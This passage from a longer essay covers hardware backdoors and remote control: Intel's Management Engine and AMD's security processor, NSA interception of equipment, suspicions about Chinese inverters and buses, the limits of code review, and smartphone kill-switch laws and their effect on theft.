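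Critics seldom discussed Intel's security reason for not providing an off switch. If software could turn the engine off, malware could too, and the owner might lose protections without noticing. Requiring someone to change a setting in person at the machine would have met most of this objection, much as Schoen's owner override would have done for the TPM. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel AMT Vulnerability Shows Intel's Management Engine Can Be Dangerous* suggested that an off switch was technically feasible and that Intel might have strategic reasons for not offering one, such as film companies' reliance on the engine for DRM.

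### AMD's processor and open firmware

Customers who disliked Intel's engine could not avoid the problem by switching to AMD. When a reader suggested this under Hackaday's 2020 article, another replied with a link about AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small ARM processor that AMD has built into its chips since about 2013. The PSP runs closed firmware, starts before the main cores and supervises their startup. It had no equivalent of AMT, so it posed less of a network risk, but owners were just as unable to inspect or replace its code.

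Campaigners thought AMD might be easier to persuade. It was the smaller company, and in March 2017 it was launching its Ryzen processors, which it hoped would win back customers from Intel. When AMD staff took questions on Reddit, users asked the company to publish the PSP's source code, or at least let owners switch the processor off. AMD replied that it had no plans to release the code but would consider doing so, and by July it had ruled that out.

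That year's flaws in Intel's engine led to a smaller concession from makers of motherboards for AMD processors, who began to release BIOS updates with an option to disable the PSP. Pearson objected that neither company's processor could ever be removed, only limited. In January 2018 a researcher at Google published a flaw in the TPM code that ran on the PSP, so AMD's customers also had to wait for firmware updates.

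AMD's refusal was not absolute. In 2011 it had published the code its processors use to set up memory and other hardware, to help coreboot's developers, but it stopped after a few generations of chips. In 2023 it announced openSIL, a new open-source library for setting up hardware, which it aimed to use in products in 2026. Also in 2023, it released the source code for the part of the PSP's firmware that protects virtual machines on its server chips. Cloud customers, who rent computers they never see and had more to offer AMD than the enthusiasts on Reddit, had been asking for evidence that this protection worked.

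OpenSIL runs on the main processor and does not replace the PSP's firmware. Anyone who wants to check what an AMD chip does before openSIL starts still has to rely mostly on AMD.

Other projects have tried to open the lowest layer, the root of trust, which checks the first software a machine runs. Google and its partners started OpenTitan in 2019 to publish the complete design of such a chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia followed in 2022 with Caliptra, an open design that manufacturers can build into data-centre processors. Researchers can examine these designs for mistakes without spending months reconstructing secret tables. But a buyer cannot easily check that the silicon matches the published design, and a chip with an open design can still refuse any firmware its manufacturer has not signed. These projects therefore do more to address the complaint that nobody can inspect the code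 than the FSF's complaint about who controls it.

Purism's laptops can run Heads, an open program that measures the start-up software and the Management Engine's firmware and compares the results with values stored in the TPM. Heads warns the owner if an attacker has restored an older version of that firmware. Critics had feared the TPM as a tool for outsiders, but here it lets the owner monitor another closed component. Purism admitted that Heads relies on the engine for some of the data it measures, so an intruder who knew this could make the engine return false data.

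### Where the campaigns stood in 2026

Intel now calls the engine the Converged Security and Management Engine. Intel has never given the public a supported way to turn it off, and the EFF's other demands remain largely unmet. The engine does more during start-up in recent chips than it did in 2017, so removing it has become less realistic. In May 2026, Intel was still maintaining its support page on the November 2017 flaws.

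Small vendors kept disabling the engine, with exceptions. System76 found that a hardware problem prevented it from doing so on the Tiger Lake generation of laptops. It later fixed a bug in its firmware and could turn the engine off again on most other generations, including the thirteenth, according to Fudzilla's *Linux based System76 prefers to shut off the Intel Management Engine*. By August 2026, System76 promised in *What is the Intel Management Engine?* to disable it only where this did not break functions such as waking from sleep. Purism still says in *Intel's Management Engine* that it is working towards complete removal. Libreboot, a free firmware project that Leah Rowe started in 2013 and that can run some old laptops with no engine firmware at all, issued a new release in January 2026.

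Intel had backed down over the Pentium III serial number within hours, but that only meant changing a default that few customers depended on. The Management Engine was necessary for starting the PC, companies used it to manage their machines, and AMD, Intel's only large rival, sold something similar. A boycott would have had to be much bigger to hurt Intel this time, and nobody organised one. Campaigners did make an off setting available to people willing to seek out a specialist laptop or reprogram their own, although Intel had created that setting for someone else.

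## Snowden's disclosures and states' distrust of foreign hardware, 2013 to 2026

Critics of the Management Engine feared that Intel had built a backdoor into it. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied from the agency. Some described how the NSA installed its own backdoors in other companies' equipment after it left the factory.

### Opened in transit

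That December the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, could divert deliveries of computer equipment to "secret workshops". Agents there loaded malware or fitted malicious hardware, according to press coverage collected by Statewatch, a civil liberties group. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA report from 2010, with photographs of staff opening a box from Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment. The procedure ran like this:

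1. The agency intercepts a server or router on its way to a target.
2. Staff at a secret location open the box and install a beacon, an implant that will contact the NSA.
3. They repack the box and send it on to the customer.
4. Once the customer has connected the equipment, the beacon calls a covert NSA server, and the agency's operators use the connection to explore the network.

*Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the NSA's account of intercepted equipment whose beacon took several months to contact the agency. The equipment was meant for Syria's state telecommunications company, and the NSA discovered only afterwards that the country's mobile network also ran over it.

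*Der Spiegel* also published 49 pages of an NSA implant catalogue from 2008 and 2009, which it probably got from someone other than Snowden. One implant hid code in the BIOS of Dell servers, and others did the same to firewalls made by Cisco, Juniper and Huawei. Fifty USB plugs with radios inside cost a little over $1 million. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA software that included the Cisco firewall implant, so at least part of the catalogue described working tools.

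*Shopping for Spy Gear*, a *Der Spiegel* article republished by Transcend, says the magazine found no sign that the companies whose products appeared in the catalogue had supported the NSA or even knew about the implants. Cisco denied working with any government to modify its products, and Juniper, Western Digital and Huawei said they knew of no such modifications. Dell made a weaker statement, that it obeyed the laws of every country in which it operated. A company under a secrecy order might have issued the same denials, but the interceptions support them, because the NSA would have had less need to open Cisco's parcels if Cisco had been cooperating.

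A leaked budget request published in September 2013 described an NSA programme that spent about $250 million a year working with technology companies to covertly influence the design of their products. The document did not name the companies, so customers abroad knew that some makers had cooperated but not which ones.

Cisco responded to the interceptions by shipping equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses unconnected to them. This made a target's parcel harder to identify, but it could not protect a customer whose order the agency had already learned about another way.

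### Lost sales

Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama on 15 May 2014, warning that the allegations, if true, would affect global sales of all American networking technology, as Scuiletti reported for PBS. A few days later, Chambers told journalists that countries needed "rules of the road" under which none of them would interfere with the supply chain, according to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes* (2014).

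Cisco said that customers in some developing economies had delayed purchases because of the NSA spying scandal, according to Silicon UK's *Cisco's Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying*. In the quarter to October 2013, Cisco's orders fell by 18 per cent in each of China, India and Mexico, 25 per cent in Brazil and 30 per cent in Russia. Several of those economies were slowing, and nobody has separated the effect of spying from the effect of tighter budgets, though the Chinese figure is often quoted as the loss caused by the disclosures.

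The best-known estimate of the total loss came from ITIF (2013), a report by a Washington think tank. It assumed that American providers of cloud computing, meaning rented computers and storage, would lose 10 to 20 per cent of the foreign market by 2016. It applied those percentages to forecasts of the market's growth and estimated a loss of $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. The percentages rested partly on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 10 per cent of foreign respondents had cancelled a project with an American provider. Respondents did not say how large those projects were, and some may have gone back to American firms later.

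Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the possible loss at up to $180 billion, a quarter of the revenue of all IT service providers. The estimate assumed that many more customers would hold back, which Forrester said would happen only if they cared more about government spying than about the benefits of the cloud. ITIF (2015) predicted that the true cost would "likely far exceed" its own upper figure of $35 billion, since other parts of the technology industry had suffered too. These forecasts show that the companies had something to fear, but the fivefold gap between the two figures comes from guesses about how customers would behave.

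### Beijing's lists and Berlin's worry

China warned its agencies about the Pentium III and Windows 98 in 1999. In May 2014, its Central Government Procurement Centre told them not to buy computers with Windows 8, in a notice about energy-saving products. The state news agency Xinhua attributed the instruction to Microsoft's decision to end support for Windows XP, which most Chinese PCs still used. In June, state television aired experts calling Windows 8 a threat to the country's security. Microsoft denied ever helping one government attack another.

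The procurement centre was also dropping foreign brands from its list of approved products. According to a Reuters analysis in Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015), Cisco had 60 products on the list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Apple, the security firm McAfee and the software firm Citrix were also dropped. Over the same period the list grew by more than 2,000 products to just under 5,000, and Shine's *Government drops foreign brands* attributed nearly all of the increase to local makers.

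This fell short of the ban some headlines announced. The lists covered smaller direct purchases, and central government bodies could still buy unlisted goods through a competitive tender, according to Black and White Borneo's copy of the Reuters story, *China blacklists Apple, Cisco, and other US tech companies* (2015). Welitzkin's *Tech firms cut from approval list* (2015) reported that IBM and Microsoft products remained available.

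Reuters reported two explanations for the removal of foreign brands from China's government purchasing list. A Beijing professor said in Fox Business' *China Drops Apple, Cisco From Government Purchases* that Snowden's revelations had become a "real concern" for China's leaders. Others thought that China was protecting its own industry. Reuters found that more than half of the foreign brands selling security products had been dropped, compared with a third of foreign brands overall, which suggests that security mattered. But Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese government bans purchase of Cisco and Apple products* noted that in August 2014 the centre had also barred Kaspersky, a Moscow-based antivirus company that no document had linked to the NSA. Both motives led to the same purchases, so Chinese officials never had to choose between them.

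German officials had no comparable operating-system industry to protect. In August 2013 the weekly *Die Zeit* published internal government papers in which officials warned against using Windows 8 on machines with TPM 2.0. They objected that the chip would be active from the first start and that its owner could not switch it off, and they feared that the administration would lose control of its own computers. The Federal Office for Information Security responded the next day. It did not warn the public against Windows 8, and it thought that using it with TPM 2.0 could make computers safer for people who did not want to manage their own security. But it confirmed "a loss of control" over both the operating system and the hardware for federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. A manufacturer's error could make a machine permanently unusable, and saboteurs might cause the same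 failure.

Neither document claimed that the chip contained a backdoor, and some of the leaked papers dated from early 2012, more than a year before Snowden's disclosures. Those disclosures drew attention to the old objection, because readers who would have ignored a dispute about chip specifications could now picture who might exploit the chip.

### Accusations without a specimen

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had placed spy chips, not much bigger than a grain of rice, on server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro. It cited 17 unnamed sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro's shares fell about 40 per cent in a day.

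Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail, and American and British security officials said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An investigation firm hired by Supermicro tested boards and found nothing. One hardware expert interviewed for the story said the attack it described closely matched theoretical ideas he had explained to the reporters. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021. Nobody has ever produced one of the chips, which is a serious weakness because thousands of people had access to such servers and strong reasons to look. The story was still plausible in 2018, because the NSA had shown that implanting hardware in transit worked.

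On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body supervised by the country's internet regulator, called Intel's Management Engine a backdoor and asked for a security review of Intel's products. It cited the High Assurance Platform setting that Positive Technologies had found in 2017, and argued that the NSA had used this to protect its own computers while leaving everyone else's exposed. The technical facts it cited were public, but they did not show that the Management Engine was a backdoor. The association also complained about processor flaws and about crashes in Intel's recent desktop chips, which were real but unrelated to spying.

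Intel, which earned more than a quarter of its revenue in China, answered that it took safety and quality seriously and would stay in touch with the authorities. The association offered no evidence that anyone had used the engine to spy on Chinese computers, and the regulator announced no review of Intel in the months that followed. In May 2023, after a security review, the regulator had barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory maker Micron, but it had not published the technical findings.

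### Radios in inverters, SIM cards in buses

A solar inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. In a May 2025 Reuters report carried by TechCentral, two unnamed people said that American experts had found communication devices in some Chinese inverters that were not listed in the product documents. One of them said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. Utilities normally put a firewall between an inverter and its maker in China, and a hidden radio would bypass it.

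Reuters could not find out how many devices the experts had examined, and pv magazine could not verify the report (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, 2025). Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the report "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for named sources. An undocumented radio can be a backdoor, but it can also be a standard part that the maker bought for several models and left out of the manual. Outsiders can't tell which without a list of the devices and what they sent.

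Inverter makers hardly need a hidden radio to control their devices remotely, because they can already do so over the internet. Világgazdaság's *Távolról is belenyúlhatnak a napelemek működésébe* (2026), drawing on the Hungarian solar association, describes inverters that accept firmware over the internet and let the maker monitor and adjust them through its cloud service. A maker could switch off many of them at once and unbalance the grid. Reuters reported that someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, apparently in a commercial dispute between two suppliers.

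The bus case involved an open channel of this kind. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county had experts examine two buses inside a mountain, where no signal could reach them. A three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL could not receive software over the air. A new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong could, through a Romanian SIM card that also gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded in October 2025 that the maker could "in theory" stop the bus. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures.

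Ruter found no attempt to stop a bus, and the connection served ordinary updates and diagnostics. Yutong rejected the conclusion and called remote intervention technically impossible, according to The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*. That denial is hard to accept in full, because Yutong can update the bus's software remotely. Yutong was right, though, that the feature is common. According to Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*, Jeppe Gaard, an executive at the Danish transport company Movia, said that any electric bus with online access could in principle be deactivated. The Dutch bus was safer because it was less connected, not because of its maker's nationality.

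Movia hired the accounting firm EY to compare electric buses from Chinese and European makers. EY found no basis for rating the Chinese buses less secure as a group, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026). Yutong, which received top marks for software updates, cites the result. But EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) pointed out that EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. The review could show that Yutong described good procedures, but not whether the company would follow them if its government ordered otherwise.

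### Why a seller cannot prove that a backdoor is absent

In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an AI accelerator and demanded, roughly, proof that the chip had no backdoor. This is harder than demonstrating a backdoor that a buyer has found, because the seller must rule out every place where one could be.

Buyers cannot reliably find a backdoor by testing a router from outside. If a router opens an administrator's session for anyone who sends it one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Opening a few machines is also unlikely to reveal a rare implant. If one router in 10,000 carries an implant and a buyer takes apart 100 at random, the chance of finding one is about 1 per cent. The NSA chose individual parcels to intercept, so a random sample could easily miss its implants.

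Reading the source code is much more effective, because the secret number has to appear in it somewhere. But reviewers who find a flaw like the one in AMT's login cannot prove whether someone put it there on purpose. They also need to know that the code they read is the code in the product. They can compile it and compare the result with the shipped version, but compilers often insert dates, file paths and other details that differ between builds, so the maker has to set up its build process to make the comparison possible. Even a perfect match does not verify the chips, and the next update replaces the software that the reviewers approved.

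Britain made the most thorough attempt to inspect foreign hardware. Huawei had supplied BT's network since the mid-2000s, and in 2010 it opened and funded the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearance examined its products. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei's own employees were checking its products, and the government set up an oversight board led by GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Documents from Snowden's collection, published in March 2014, showed that the NSA had itself broken into Huawei's headquarters network and copied source code, both to look for links with the Chinese army and to exploit equipment that Huawei sold to other countries.

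The oversight board's early reports were favourable, but in 2018 it could give only limited assurance. The following year it explained that the centre could not yet confirm in general that the source code it reviewed matched what British operators were running. One product contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, some with known flaws, so anyone fixing a flaw in one copy would have had to find the others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, said it did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. It blamed poor engineering, which left holes that any capable attacker could use.

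In July 2020 the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It did so because American sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and the NCSC judged that it could not vouch for the replacements. Ten years of review had uncovered serious bugs and helped operators manage them, but had neither found a backdoor nor cleared Huawei.

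Other companies opened their code to governments. Microsoft set up a review centre in Beijing in 2016, and Kaspersky opened one in Zurich in 2018. The American government still banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, arguing that Russia could force the company to misuse its access to customers' computers. Code review cannot rule out that risk, because a company could send different code later.

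### Buying at home

China has done the most to replace foreign suppliers with domestic ones instead of checking the foreign ones. In 2017 Microsoft offered the Chinese government a special edition of Windows 10, developed with a state-owned company, that let officials use their own encryption and remove unwanted features. Guidelines issued in December 2023 went further, steering government buyers away from Intel and AMD processors and towards an approved list that included Huawei's.

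Buying domestic hardware protects a state against a foreign government's orders to a manufacturer, but it does not make the hardware easier to inspect. The Chinese firm Hygon, for example, built server processors on a design licensed from AMD and kept a security processor similar to AMD's in them. A Chinese ministry that buys one has to trust Hygon just as an American buyer has to trust AMD, although the ministry can call in Hygon's managers for questioning.

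Europe has moved in the same direction on inverters by restricting funding. On 23 April 2026 the European Commission barred EU funds, including loans from the European Investment Bank, from energy projects using inverters from suppliers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rule also covers companies that those countries own or control, wherever they build. PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026) noted that, of the four, only China mattered as a source of renewable energy equipment. Money.bg's *Защо ЕС вече няма да финансира енергийни проекти с китайски инвертори* reported that Huawei and Sungrow inverters already serve more than 220 gigawatts of European solar capacity.

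The Commission estimated that inverters make up about 5 per cent of the cost of a large solar plant and that switching suppliers would raise the total by less than 2 per cent, which implies that it expected the alternatives to cost up to 40 per cent more. Europe's solar manufacturers, who stood to gain, said they could already make over 100 gigawatts a year. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, expected the rule to reduce solar and storage installations in the EU by 3 per cent between 2027 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026).

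Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported that the Commission kept its 1 November deadline, although investors and the renewable energy industry had asked for more time. From that date, projects already receiving EU money must exclude high-risk suppliers, with exemptions for long delays or pressing political or security reasons. Világgazdaság stressed that this is a condition of funding and not an import ban, so a homeowner can still buy a Chinese inverter. The European Investment Bank financed about a fifth of the EU's new solar capacity in 2025.

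*EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft in which the European Commission would name companies instead of countries. In January the Commission had also proposed a law that would make operators remove telecommunications equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. China's commerce ministry sent a 30-page objection and threatened to retaliate against European companies.

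### Cutting the connection

Ruter could use a simpler remedy because the Yutong bus had only one route between the outside world and its critical systems. Staff can cut that route, and Ruter was also building a way to delay incoming messages so that it could inspect updates before they reached the bus. EY also recommended contracts that let an operator disconnect functions, for instance by removing the SIM card. Operators can take these measures without proving what Yutong intends, but they need a machine that works while disconnected. Ruter warned that buses with more driver assistance and autonomy would be harder to isolate.

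Operators have mostly chosen these precautions over changing suppliers. Movia calculated in 2025 that avoiding Chinese buses would cost it an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year, and in September 2026 it promised tighter security instead (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026, *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*). Zurich ordered Yutong buses for 2027, relying on an international vehicle cybersecurity rule and on tests by hired hackers (Watson, *Sicherheitsbedenken bei den China-Bussen?*). Ruter would like to buy more European buses, and a three-year postponement of its zero-emission target, which it blamed on bad roads, could give it time to do so (Viseth, 2026, *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa*).

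In August 2026, Norway's government proposed limiting public purchases of buses from countries with which it has no security agreement, including China, and allowing exceptions to its zero-emission rule on security grounds. It accepted comments until 19 November and had not imposed any ban by then.

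## Smartphone kill-switch laws and a mandated remote disable that was accepted, 2012 to 2026

In 2013, American prosecutors began campaigning for every smartphone to have a "kill switch" that could disable it remotely. California made the feature compulsory, and few phone owners objected. In 2025, by contrast, Norwegian and Danish transport companies worried that a manufacturer could stop their buses remotely.

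Kill-switch laws were a response to smartphone theft. The product-testing magazine Consumer Reports estimated that thieves took 1.6 million smartphones from Americans in 2012 and 3.1 million in 2013. Prosecutors publicised these figures in their *Joint Statement From A.G. Schneiderman And D.A. Gascón On Consumer Reports Projections* (2014). A thief could wipe a phone and resell it for hundreds of dollars, and gangs shipped phones abroad in bulk.

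### Prosecutors against the carriers

In June 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, and San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, launched Secure Our Smartphones, a coalition of police, prosecutors and other officials. San Francisco police estimated that half of all thefts in the city involved a mobile device, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *NYC, San Francisco aim to stop 'Apple picking' phone muggings*.

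Samsung had already developed a switch, but the mobile carriers did not want it on the phones they sold. According to Phone Scoop, Gascón had seen emails between Samsung and the carriers suggesting that the carriers feared losing profits from phone insurance. Schneiderman alleged that the biggest carriers had all refused at about the same time and asked whether they had discussed it. The emails suggest a motive but don't prove collusion. The carriers' trade association, CTIA, argued mainly that the industry was already dealing with theft and that different rules in each state would cause trouble for manufacturers.

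Apple announced its own answer, Activation Lock, in the same week as the prosecutors' launch, so it must have been working on the feature before then. It released the lock that September. It works like this:

1. The owner signs in to an Apple account and turns on Find My iPhone. Apple's servers record that this phone belongs to that account.
2. A thief erases the phone to get past its passcode.
3. An erased iPhone has to contact Apple's servers before anyone can use it, and it sends them its identifiers.
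4. The servers find the owner's account, and the phone asks for that account's password. Without the password it stays at the set-up screen.

Keeping the phone offline does not help the thief, because an erased phone cannot be set up without Apple's permission. A phone in ordinary use does not need that permission, so losing its signal does not lock it. Apple runs the servers and could in principle refuse to activate any phone.

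### Why the default mattered

The main value of a lock is that it makes stealing phones less profitable, and this effect depends on how many people use one. It does little for someone whose phone is already gone. Suppose a thief can sell a working phone for $300 and a locked one for $50 as parts, and cannot tell which he is taking. He makes $250 per phone on average if one in five is locked, and $75 if nine in ten are. The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014) compared this to vaccination, which stops a disease from spreading only when most people are vaccinated.

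In April 2014, sixteen companies voluntarily promised that new models made for sale in the US after July 2015 would come with a free tool to wipe a lost phone, lock it, prevent its reactivation and reverse all this if the owner got it back. They included Apple, Google, Samsung, the four largest carriers and the phone insurer Asurion. The prosecutors were not satisfied, because owners would have to turn the tool on themselves.

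### Minnesota and California

Minnesota's governor signed the first state kill-switch law on 14 May 2014, and California's signed a stricter one on 25 August. Both applied to smartphones made on or after 1 July 2015.

| | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone must have | "Antitheft functionality", installed or free to download | A lock that survives a factory reset and that the owner can reverse |
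| What the lock must disable | Not specified | Calls, texts, internet and apps, but not emergency calls |
| Default | Not specified | The phone must prompt the owner to turn the lock on during set-up |
| Who may trigger it | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who may switch the protection off | Not specified | The owner, or someone the owner chooses |
| Government use | Not mentioned | Subject to the state's rules on cutting off communications |
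| Penalty | None stated for phone makers | $500 to $2,500 per phone, for retailers who knowingly sell one without it |

Minnesota's requirement was so loose that a phone able to download a free tracking app might have met it. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) reported criticism that the law was toothless and did not require a kill switch. Most of the act, *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), regulates dealers in used phones, who must record the seller's identity, pay by cheque or electronic transfer, and film the seller's face.

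California's bill stalled in the state Senate in April. Thompson (2014), in *California smartphone 'kill switch' bill advances*, reported that amendments then ended Apple's and Microsoft's opposition, and the Senate passed the bill by 26 votes to 8 on 8 May. By the summer, according to the Consumer Federation of California, Gascón's office said that companies making 97 per cent of the smartphones sold in the US had dropped their opposition. CTIA remained opposed, and had signed a letter complaining that the bill would leave a stolen phone "permanently inoperable", although the bill required the lock to be reversible.

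In a change from the Clipper dispute, consumer groups such as Consumers Union sided with the police against much of the telecommunications industry. London's mayor, Boris Johnson, and its Metropolitan Police also wrote to California in support.

The two laws gave companies other than Apple a reason to add kill switches sooner. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), who had covered Clipper for *Time*, noted that Google and Microsoft promised them only after Minnesota had acted. Google announced its opt-in version, Factory Reset Protection, in October. By then Apple had made its lock the default on new iPhones, according to ITPro's *Smartphone kill switches cut phone theft rates in London*. CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015) reported that when California's rule took effect, manufacturers indicated that most phones sold nationwide would meet it.

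### Police, hackers and the switch

The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the bill in a letter of 16 June 2014. EFF (2014) did not object to locks themselves, and noted that owners could already choose among more than 30 anti-theft products besides Apple's. It feared that a legal requirement would fix one design in place and crowd out better ones. Its more serious objection was that the bill did not specify who could activate the switch, and that a hacker or the police might be able to trigger anything an owner could. It called the mandated feature a "backdoor".

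The final law did not specify who could initiate the lock. In the text at Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), only the owner or someone the owner chooses may turn the protection off, but the lock takes effect "once initiated and successfully communicated". The one restriction covers government agencies, whose requests to interrupt service must follow a statute California passed in 2013.

That statute, section 7908 of the Public Utilities Code, required a court order before a government body could cut off anyone's service. The judge had to find that there was probable cause to believe someone was using the service unlawfully, that the public faced serious and immediate danger, and that the interruption was narrow enough to respect free speech. In an extreme emergency, officials could act first and apply for the order within six hours, or at most 24, according to the text at Public.Law.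 In EFF's reading, section 7908 gave officials "the necessary legal roadmap" for using the switch that the other law put in every phone.

An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2014) described a scenario in which police disabled every phone at a protest. It cited the 2011 decision by BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, to shut down mobile service in four stations before a planned demonstration against the police. It also cited the ongoing protests in Ferguson, Missouri, where officers had ordered people to stop filming. BART and its police department were both registered supporters of the kill-switch bill. But the BART example also weakens the argument, because BART cut service through the network and didn't need a kill switch in anyone's phone. To disable phones individually, the police would have to identify them and get Apple or Google to cooperate.

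No case has come to light of American police using the anti-theft lock against protesters. Hackers were a more immediate problem. In May 2014, weeks before EFF's letter, attackers used passwords they had obtained for Australians' Apple accounts to lock the owners' iPhones and iPads, then demanded about $100 to release them. The attackers had not broken the lock itself, and people who had set a passcode could get back in without paying.

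California repealed section 7908 in 2017 and moved its rules to the Penal Code through *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (LegiScan, 2017). *Penal Code section 11473* (Public.Law) keeps essentially the same test for a court order. The kill-switch law still referred to the repealed section in December 2025, according to Legalfina's copy of *Section § 22760*. A court would probably apply the new rules anyway, but the outdated reference suggests that people were paying little attention to the limit that had most worried critics of the kill-switch bill.

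### Did the locks reduce theft?

In February 2015 officials in New York, San Francisco and London released figures showing falls in phone theft, which they credited to kill switches. From January 2013 to December 2014, phone robberies in New York fell by 16 per cent and iPhone robberies by 25 per cent. In San Francisco the falls were 27 and 40 per cent, according to *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*. For London, *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015) put the fall in phone thefts from people at 40 per cent, while NDTV reported that smartphone theft had dropped by half.

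These falls came before the laws took effect, so the laws did not cause them directly. At most, the threat of legislation led manufacturers to introduce kill switches sooner, which is more plausible for Google and Microsoft than for Apple, whose phones account for the largest falls.

It is harder to tell whether the lock caused these declines, because crime was falling anyway. *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* (2015) reports that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22 per cent from 2013 to 2014, while those involving smartphones fell by 27 per cent. If smartphones were involved in half of the total, as the city's police had estimated, the other robberies and thefts fell by about 17 per cent. That leaves about ten percentage points that something specific to phones could explain. Policing also changed. San Francisco's transit agency hired more officers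 with a $1 million federal grant and reported 77 per cent fewer smartphone thefts on its system.

The comparison between brands is better evidence of the lock's effect. Early San Francisco figures showed thefts of Apple phones falling by 38 per cent while thefts of Samsung phones, which mostly had no such lock yet, rose by 12 per cent. More police on the buses would have protected owners of both brands, so policing does not explain the difference. Some thieves had probably switched to phones they could still sell, which moved part of the theft from iPhone owners to other people. Prosecutors wanted a universal lock to prevent this.

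Results elsewhere were weaker. Police data collected by *The Wall Street Journal* showed iPhone thefts down 11 per cent in Oakland and 17 per cent in Austin, but up 32 per cent in Seattle (9to5Mac, *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*). Gascón's explanation was that older iPhones were not locked by default and that thieves could still sell locked ones for parts. Nationally, Consumer Reports estimated 2.1 million thefts in 2014, a third fewer than the year before, but warned that a change in its survey method could account for some of the drop (Consumer Reports, 2015). The locks probably reduced theft, but by less than the officials claimed and by amounts that varied from place to place.

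### Locked phones with honest owners

A lock that stops a thief also stops someone who bought a used phone whose previous owner forgot to sign out. CoPIRG, a Colorado consumer group, reported in 2019 that one recycler, the Wireless Alliance, had received about 66,000 locked iPhones in three years, mostly through donations. Many would have worked well for a second owner, but the recycler could only break them up for parts or scrap them. Apple will remove a lock for someone with proof of purchase, which recyclers do not have for donated phones. Refurbishers asked for a way to have a phone unlocked after confirming that it was not on any list of stolen phones.

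Blocklists of stolen phones use the IMEI, a 15-digit hardware identifier that a phone sends whenever it joins a mobile network. After an owner reports a theft, the carrier adds the number to a shared blocklist, and participating networks block that phone from connecting. British networks have done this since the early 2000s, and the large American carriers agreed in 2012 to build a common database.

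Blocking a phone's IMEI has two weaknesses that a lock tied to an account does not. A thief with the right tools can change the number, just as software could fake the Pentium III's, although Britain made changing an IMEI a crime in 2002. Networks in other countries also need not check the list of blocked phones. The legislator who wrote California's bill argued that British experience had shown databases to be ineffective on their own, and that an American one would not help once a phone had gone overseas.

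### London's second campaign

London needed another campaign against phone theft in the 2020s, even though nearly every new phone had a lock. Thieves had found ways round the locks. Some watched a victim type the passcode before snatching the phone, then used it to change the account password and remove the lock. Others exported phones or stripped them for parts. The Met found adverts on Snapchat offering children up to £380 for a stolen iPhone. Of the 587,498 phones stolen in the capital between 2017 and February 2024, the Met and other finders recovered only 2.4 per cent.

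The Met wanted Apple and Google to refuse their online services to any phone whose IMEI was on the stolen list, anywhere in the world. When MPs on the Commons technology committee pressed the companies on this in June 2025, Apple's representative said it would open a new route for fraud. Activation Lock is controlled by the person who knows the account password, but an IMEI block is triggered by a report, so someone could sell a phone, report it stolen and leave the buyer with a dead handset, or threaten an owner with a false report. The police replied that the companies were putting little effort into a problem that also led to sales of replacement phones.

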